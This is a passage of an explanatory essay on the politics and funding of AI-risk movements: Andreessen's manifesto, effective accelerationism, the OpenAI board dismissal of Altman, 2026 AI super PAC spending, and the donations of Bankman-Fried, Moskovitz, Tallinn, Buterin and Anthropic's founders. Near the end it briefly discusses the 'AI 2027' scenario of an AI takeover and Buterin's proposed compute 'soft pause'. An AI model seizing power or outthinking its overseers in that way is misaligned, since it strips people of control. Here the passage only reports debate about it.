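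The manifesto's best-known claim is that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and that these deaths are "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) questioned whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. But some people do want to pause the most powerful general systems, which may also be the most useful for medicine, so Andreessen's point deserves a fuller answer.

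Andreessen's disagreement with AI safety supporters is mostly about how dangerous AI is, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, so that a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths. Suppose also that AI might kill all eight billion people now alive, and that the delay lowers the chance of this by Δp. The delay then saves Δp × 8 billion lives on average, which equals the 60 million lost when Δp = 60 million / 8 billion = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points. If the delay reduces the risk by more than that, it saves lives overall, even without counting future generations. Andreessen can ignore the lives saved by delay only because he treats the risk as zero.

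Some academic readers nevertheless class the manifesto as longtermist. Like longtermists, Andreessen hopes for a very large future, with 50 billion people on Earth and many more on other planets, and he asks what world his readers are building for their children's children. But his stated reason for hurrying is that people will die soon without AI. He never argues that the interests of future people should outweigh those of people alive today, which is the moral priority that defines longtermism. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" implies that he should instead accept a long delay for a small gain in safety.

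The word "TESCREAList" in Andreessen's Twitter profile is even weaker evidence, since people often adopt an opponent's insult as a joke. He may also have meant that he liked parts of the bundle, as the manifesto names Ray Kurzweil among its "patron saints". But he can hardly have meant that he accepted all seven ideologies when he was calling the central concern of one of them a cult.

### Effective accelerationism

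The first two "patron saints" on Andreessen's list are the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, who helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the response as a mix of approval, criticism and puzzlement. Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI start-up Extropic. He defended his ideas under both names in Bankless' *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024).

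The e/acc movement opposed effective altruism from the beginning, and its name is a parody of "effective altruism". In an online conversation with Andreessen (transcript, diyhpl.us 2023), Verdon recalls that he and his friends "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it. He saw both groups as part of a wider class of people who want to control how others live.

Verdon and Bayeslord set out a theory for the movement in July 2022, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter can organise itself to absorb and use up energy. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more energy, and they explain life, intelligence and capitalism as successively better ways of capturing it. They also cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies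 more among its members. They argue that regulation slows the whole process by reducing variety. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" by letting markets develop new technology freely, and they contrast this view with that of the "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism.

The physics supports a narrower claim. The theorem the *Notes* rely on compares the chance that a process runs forwards with the chance that it runs backwards. In its simplest form, the ratio is e^(ΔS/k), where ΔS is the entropy, or disorder, that the process creates and k is Boltzmann's constant. This helps explain why a broken egg doesn't reassemble itself, but it doesn't rank possible civilisations by how much energy they use.

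Under Fisher's theorem, variety helps a population adapt because failures die out and successes multiply. Adaptation stops if a single failure kills everyone. Verdon and Bayeslord would have to show that AI cannot cause such a failure, but they only assume it.

Even if the physics were entirely correct, it would not settle what people ought to do. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor might be right about the nitrogen cycle, but nobody would accept that as a reason to let her die.

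### Do the two camps want the same future?

Verdon's writing somewhat supports Torres's claim that accelerationists and effective altruists are having a family quarrel. The *Notes* disclaim any "particular allegiance" to biological life and say that intelligence must move into other materials to reach the stars, which resembles Bostrom's picture of simulated minds around distant suns. The two movements also share a history. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a veteran of the extropian mailing lists writes that e/acc is about "all the things we used to discuss" there.

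The claim fits Andreessen less well. He imagines billions more people, with machines working for them, and insists that humans will always be the masters of technology. Despite its title, the manifesto's section "Becoming Technological Supermen" recommends technical education, practical skills and teamwork. He and Verdon are allies against regulation, but they disagree on whether the future should belong to humans.

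Verdon and Bostrom also differ more than their visions of space suggest. For Bostrom, the simulated minds matter because their lives could be worth living, so a galaxy full of machines that felt nothing would be a catastrophe. The *Notes* dismiss that possibility because evolution would favor conscious intelligences over unconscious ones, but they offer no evidence for this claim. If it is false, the process that Verdon wants to speed up could produce the outcome that longtermists are trying to prevent. The two sides still disagree about this risk, despite the premises that Brennan found on both.

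### The OpenAI board and the investors

The argument reached a much larger audience on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The company reinstated him within a week. According to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, journalists presented the affair as a battle between effective altruists who wanted to slow AI development and accelerationists who did not.

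Two of the six directors fit that account. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur, had worked in the effective altruism movement. The other four were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

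Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, blamed effective altruism within days. In *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also mocked Toner's job title. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* deplored the outcome that investors were celebrating, but it too called Altman's return a victory for effective accelerationists.

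Later evidence mostly contradicts Khosla's explanation. Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo, neither of whom came from effective altruism. In March 2024 WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI had hired to investigate, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as a cause. OpenAI, which Altman was running again by then, published only a summary of the review. But the directors' own accounts also focus on his honesty. Toner said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had misinformed it about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of persistent lying.

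The movement's ideas may still have influenced what happened next. When staff threatened to leave, Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. Many investors would find that alarming, whatever the reasons for the dismissal.

### From the boardroom to the ballot

By 2025 both sides had moved into electoral politics. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), launched that August with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that Brockman and his wife were also among the largest donors. Its rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has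 significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million.

Their biggest contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Andreessen's side did not gain an obvious ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

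David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, brought Andreessen's argument about bootleggers into the administration. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would suit it. He also says that organisations linked to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026).

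The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism grew in September 2026, after several AI executives called for slower development. The Defense Department's @DoWCTO account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary in charge of research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that officials were deliberately casting effective altruists as the enemy.

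The label doesn't fit many of the people who had asked for the slowdown. Musk supported it, and so did Altman, whom effective altruists had supposedly tried to remove. Scribner notes that neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist, though many of the company's early staff and funders had ties to the movement. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that the label was useful anyway because attacking an unfamiliar, mostly left-leaning movement can discredit much more widely held worries about AI. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

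The accelerationists' money achieved little in the November elections. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups spent $250 million between them, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

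Safety supporters could not claim the result as an endorsement of effective altruism. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger about data centres. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. Neither Andreessen's manifesto nor MacAskill's philosophy had dealt much with this local grievance.

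## Which billionaires have funded these movements and shared their views?

The accelerationists were attacking movements that other wealthy people in technology had supported for more than a decade. Gebru and Torres put the donors and their opponents on one list, but even the donors differ in wealth and belief. Moskovitz is a billionaire through his Facebook shares, and Anthropic's founders are billionaires through their shares in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried was worth as much as $26 billion before he lost everything. Buterin's wealth rises and falls with the price of ether, the currency of his Ethereum network. It passed a billion dollars in May 2021, but a year later he said he was no longer a billionaire. Tallinn holds much of his wealth in cryptocurrency and private shares, so outsiders can only guess at the total.

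### Bankman-Fried and the ethics of risk

Bankman-Fried was a physics student at MIT when MacAskill took him to lunch in 2012 and made the case for earning to give. He was already a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by how much they add to total wellbeing, and he liked the argument. He joined the trading firm Jane Street, gave away about half his salary and then worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2017 he founded a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, largely with effective altruists' money and staff, and in 2019 he started FTX.

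In February 2022 Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year to improve the long-run future. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had written an influential thesis on longtermism, ran the fund, and MacAskill advised it. By September it had committed about $160 million, including some $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bankman-Fried also paid for most of a campaign that spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who wanted to prevent pandemics, in a congressional primary that Flynn lost.

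FTX went bankrupt that November. Bankman-Fried had secretly moved customers' deposits to Alameda, which spent them on investments, property and political donations. The trial judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023, and he is serving 25 years. Effective Ventures, then the Centre's parent charity, repaid nearly $27 million to the bankrupt company.

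Bankman-Fried is still fighting the verdict. The trial judge denied him a new trial in April 2026 (Bloomberg, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge*, 2026), and the appeals court upheld his conviction in June. That month, Grigera Naón (2026) reported that he had a pardon request pending and that a White House spokesperson thought it unlikely to succeed. In September he petitioned the Supreme Court, according to Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026). He argues that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments would have covered the losses. FTX's shares in Anthropic did help repay customers, as White notes, but the Supreme Court held in 2025 that getting money through a material lie is fraud even if the victim ultimately loses nothing.

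Some critics think effective altruist reasoning led Bankman-Fried to take such risks. Most people should be cautious with money because a second million dollars does less for them than the first. Bankman-Fried argued that this hardly applies to donors, because there are always more strangers to help. He concluded that donors should seek the highest average return, even at a high risk of ruin. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would keep playing a hypothetical game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would, with some caveats.

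Bankman-Fried was willing to stake everything in Cowen's game, where each round multiplies the expected number of worlds by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.02^10, or about 1.22, but the chance that anything survives is 0.51^10, about one in 840. The standard formula for a cautious gambler, who values each doubling of wealth equally, is to stake only the difference between the chances of winning and losing, which here is 0.51 − 0.49, or 2% of the total.

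Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried rejected rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" and thought only the greatest good mattered. She was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, but her account fits what he had told Cowen. Torres (2026) goes further in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, saying that the movement "produced" him and citing an early paper in which MacAskill discussed working for "immoral organizations" to give more to charity.

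Defenders of effective altruism reply that Sam Bankman-Fried broke rules the movement's leaders had already stated. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before FTX collapsed, warns against calculations that justify harm for good results. Brennan points out that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity MacAskill co-founded, has consistently advised against harmful jobs. Brennan also thinks Jane Street was at worst useless, so working there to fund medicine for poor children was nothing like stealing from customers.

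Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, wrote in September 2022 that maximising any one idea of the good is perilous, and that effective altruists mostly avoided trouble through ordinary moderation. His essay supports part of both readings. The leaders did tell people not to cause harm for the greater good, but at least one of them knew that the movement's logic could lead a determined person to do so anyway. They also had reason to worry about Bankman-Fried in particular. Several of Alameda's early staff left in 2018 over his conduct, and *Time* reported in 2023 that some of them had warned MacAskill and other leaders about him.

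Bankman-Fried probably believed in effective altruism, though he cast doubt on this himself. Days after the bankruptcy, Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist sympathetic to the movement, asked him in private messages whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front. He replied that this wasn't all of it, "but it's a lot", and mocked the "dumb game we woke westerners play" of saying the right things to be liked. He later said he had meant companies' efforts to look good, not his giving. If the messages were sincere, they weaken the claim that moral philosophy drove him. But he gave away half his pay as an unknown trader, when it did little for his reputation. The movement gave him a reason to get as rich as possible, and he was willing to ignore its warnings about how to do it.

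### Moskovitz's divided portfolio

Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given far more than Bankman-Fried. In the early 2010s they began working with GiveWell, a charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded. The partnership became Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The money has gone to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective altruism community.

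In a 2023 count on LessWrong, Stephen McAleese found that about $336 million of the $2.8 billion Open Philanthropy had given by then, or 12%, had gone to AI safety. In July 2026 the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mainly funds health programmes in poor countries, to $1 billion. Nobody who accepted strong longtermism without reservation would divide the money this way. Unlike Bankman-Fried, who made an all-or-nothing bet, Open Philanthropy set aside money for several moral outlooks, such as one that gives great weight to animals and another that gives great weight to future generations, because any of them might be wrong. It called this method "worldview diversification".

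Moskovitz has also pulled back from parts of the movement. In 2024 the couple's foundation stopped funding several areas, including work on the moral status of digital minds and rationalist community building. He explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that such grants used up his attention and reputation as well as his money. He has little in common politically with some of the other men on Gebru and Torres's list. He is a major donor to Democrats and has publicly accused Musk's Tesla of misleading its customers.

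Moskovitz has a conflict of interest in AI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. 钛媒体's *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？*, a Chinese interview about effective altruism, describes a September 2026 argument over METR, which tests Anthropic's models. Kevin Bass, an independent researcher, objected that Moskovitz funded METR while holding a large stake in Anthropic.

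The couple had moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, their spokesperson told *The New York Times*. That removes much of the personal motive, but they haven't disclosed which nonprofit, so outsiders can't check whether the groups the couple funds stand to gain when Anthropic's shares rise. The technology journalist Afra, a guest in the interview, called Bass's argument a conspiracy theory because these donors have always been open about wanting to keep AI under control. She worried more that a movement with so much money decides which problems people think are important. She said older think tanks in Washington struggle to hire AI analysts because organisations funded by effective altruists attract the best young candidates.

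### Tallinn's investments in what he fears

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009. He wrote to Yudkowsky, met him in California to question him about his argument, and began funding his institute. He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. Unlike Thiel, an earlier donor, Tallinn accepted Yudkowsky's warning about AI.

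Tallinn promised to fund grants worth at least 20,000 ether a year from 2020 to 2024, valued at each year's lowest price. In 2024 this came to $42 million (20,000 × $2,100), and he gave about $51 million. Much of his money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Several advisers each estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at each charity, and a computer program uses their estimates to work out how each adviser would spend a given budget. Tallinn then decides how much weight to give each adviser. The method draws on the rationalists' habit of turning judgements into numbers, but prevents any one person's estimates from determining all the grants.

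He has also helped finance the companies whose work he fears. He was an early investor in DeepMind and in 2021 led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He defended this by arguing that investors who worried about safety could displace those who didn't, and would have some influence inside the companies. By 2023 he was less sure, telling Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation".

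Tallinn signed the 2023 pause letter while he had money in Anthropic, which the pause would have affected. Signing is better evidence of belief than a grant, since the pause could have cost him money. But it doesn't answer the objection to his investments, because he may have helped add a competitor to a race he wanted to stop. If Anthropic could have found other backers in 2021, though, he gained influence over the company without speeding anything up.

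### Buterin's middle way

Vitalik Buterin made his largest gift to these movements in Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. In 2021 its creators had sent him half of all the coins, unasked, as a publicity stunt. He gave some to Covid relief in India and some, then worth about $665 million on paper, to the Future of Life Institute. This was not much of a sacrifice, but he could have kept the coins. He has also given Yudkowsky's institute more than $5 million.

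Vitalik (2023) set out his own views more clearly in *My techno-optimism*, a response to Andreessen's manifesto. He shares Andreessen's hope that technology will make the future far better, but argues that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit will not automatically lead it in the right direction. He thanks people on both sides of the debate for comments, including Tallinn, Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's institute and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm.

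Buterin calls his position d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy. He asks whether each technology makes defending easier than attacking. He thinks free societies do better where defence is easy, and gives Switzerland's mountains as an example. The technologies he favours include air filtering and faster vaccines against pandemics, secure hardware and cryptography against hackers, and tools such as Community Notes, which lets users of Musk's social network add corrections to misleading posts. He also wants infrastructure that communities can run themselves if larger systems fail.

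Buterin told accelerationists that d/acc was a more selective form of their view. He told effective altruists that it was close to "differential technology development", Bostrom's proposal to speed up protective inventions and slow down dangerous ones, but put more emphasis on democracy. He agreed with neither camp on AI. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at about 10%, far higher than Andreessen would accept. But he also feared a world in which one company or government controlled the only superintelligence.

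In January 2025 he proposed stronger measures, in case AI advanced too fast for defences to keep up. The first was to make the users, operators and developers of AI systems legally liable for harm. If that wasn't enough, governments could prepare a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need permission every week from three international bodies, and the permission would cover all such chips or none, so no government could switch off its rivals' machines while keeping its own running.

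Accelerationists can object that someone has to decide which technologies count as defensive, and that customers already pay for vaccines and security software. The first version of d/acc largely avoids the first objection because developers and donors choose for themselves. But the soft pause gives three international bodies power over most advanced computing, the kind of authority Thiel fears.

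People who share Yudkowsky's fears have a different complaint, which is that air filters and secure software may help against terrorists or an ordinary AI but would not necessarily stop a system that could outthink everyone defending against it. Buterin gave a partial answer in July 2025, when he criticised *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of an AI takeover. He argued that *AI 2027* gives the attacking AI extraordinary new abilities while assuming that human defences barely improve. This is a fair point about the scenario, but it depends on defenders having strong AI that they can trust. Both sides can also point out that many tools serve attack and defence equally well. For example, a program that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. Buterin also has a financial interest, because wider use of cryptographic networks could raise the value of his ether.

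He has since become more doubtful about effective altruism, which he helped to fund. The second part of 网易's Chinese interview *对话Vitalik* (2026) is about how he began to rethink the movement after giving away hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Anthropic's founders and the share sale

Anthropic has seven co-founders, and several have old ties to effective altruism. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) draws on a *New York Times* investigation that traced Dario Amodei's involvement back to 2008. In 2010 Amodei wrote on GiveWell's blog about whether to give $10,000 to a group preventing tuberculosis in adults or to one vaccinating African children. He leaned towards the tuberculosis group at first because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Daniela Amodei married Karnofsky, and their 2017 wedding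 website described both as excited about effective altruism. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

Dario said in 2023 that he was not an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Shultz finds these denials absurd, and Daniela's does seem inconsistent with her wedding website. But people can change their minds in eight years, and after Bankman-Fried's fraud both had good reason to avoid the name even if their views hadn't changed.

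In *EA Safety*, the blogger Venkatesh Rao (2026) groups effective altruism, rationalism, longtermism and much of AI safety into one "EA formation". He avoids the argument about labels by including anyone whose way of acting these ideas have shaped, whatever they call themselves. By that test, the Amodeis probably belong. But the test can't separate people who still hold the ideas from people who only learned to think with them, the same weakness Brennan found in TESCREAL. Rao's own criticism is that people in the formation are good at quantifying their uncertainty but poor at doubting the moral framework that produces the numbers. He thinks they now have enough power to need outside checks.

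Anthropic's founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, making their pledge worth $112 billion, according to Pollard. Their combined stake is therefore about $140 billion, or $20 billion each if they hold equal amounts. The company is also putting 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes what the company's giving costs its other investors.

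These sums are very large compared with what the movement spends now. Compact, a magazine critical of effective altruism, counted $1.25 billion in spending by six sympathetic grantmakers in 2025. The founders' pledge alone would pay for about ninety years at that rate. Two months before Anthropic's stock market listing, Torres called the company "basically an EA organization" and predicted that billions would flow to the movement. That seems likely, but nobody knows how many billions, because the founders' promise to give the money away doesn't commit them to effective altruist causes. At least one of them plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for American children.

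Critics also worry that the money will make the movement less independent. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies, and that people who put humanity first should lead the opposition instead. This problem could arise even if everyone acted in good faith. If a safety group persuaded governments to restrict AI and Anthropic's shares fell by 10%, the founders' pledge would lose $11.2 billion, more than Coefficient Giving has directed in twelve years. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely on any one funder. Gifts from thousands of Anthropic employees would spread the decisions among more people, but the employees' wealth would still depend on one company.

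Dario Amodei called for slower AI development two months before the flotation, when investors might have preferred him to keep quiet. This is some evidence that money has not silenced him, but a slowdown that held every company back could also protect a leading company's position. According to 钛媒体, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, while a separate trust, created to protect humanity's long-term interests, can elect most of the board. Founders can name people to inherit their voting power if they become unable to use it, but the names are secret.

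Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, doubts that all the promised money will reach charity, because a utilitarian can often persuade himself that what suits him also serves the general good. She recounts a former employee's story of being asked in an interview whether he would give away two-thirds of his shares. He couldn't tell whether the job depended on his answer. He said yes, then left before he received any shares. Many current employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI's new rich to give more urgently than earlier tycoons, but told Pollard that few technology executives have ever "actually managed to empty the safe".
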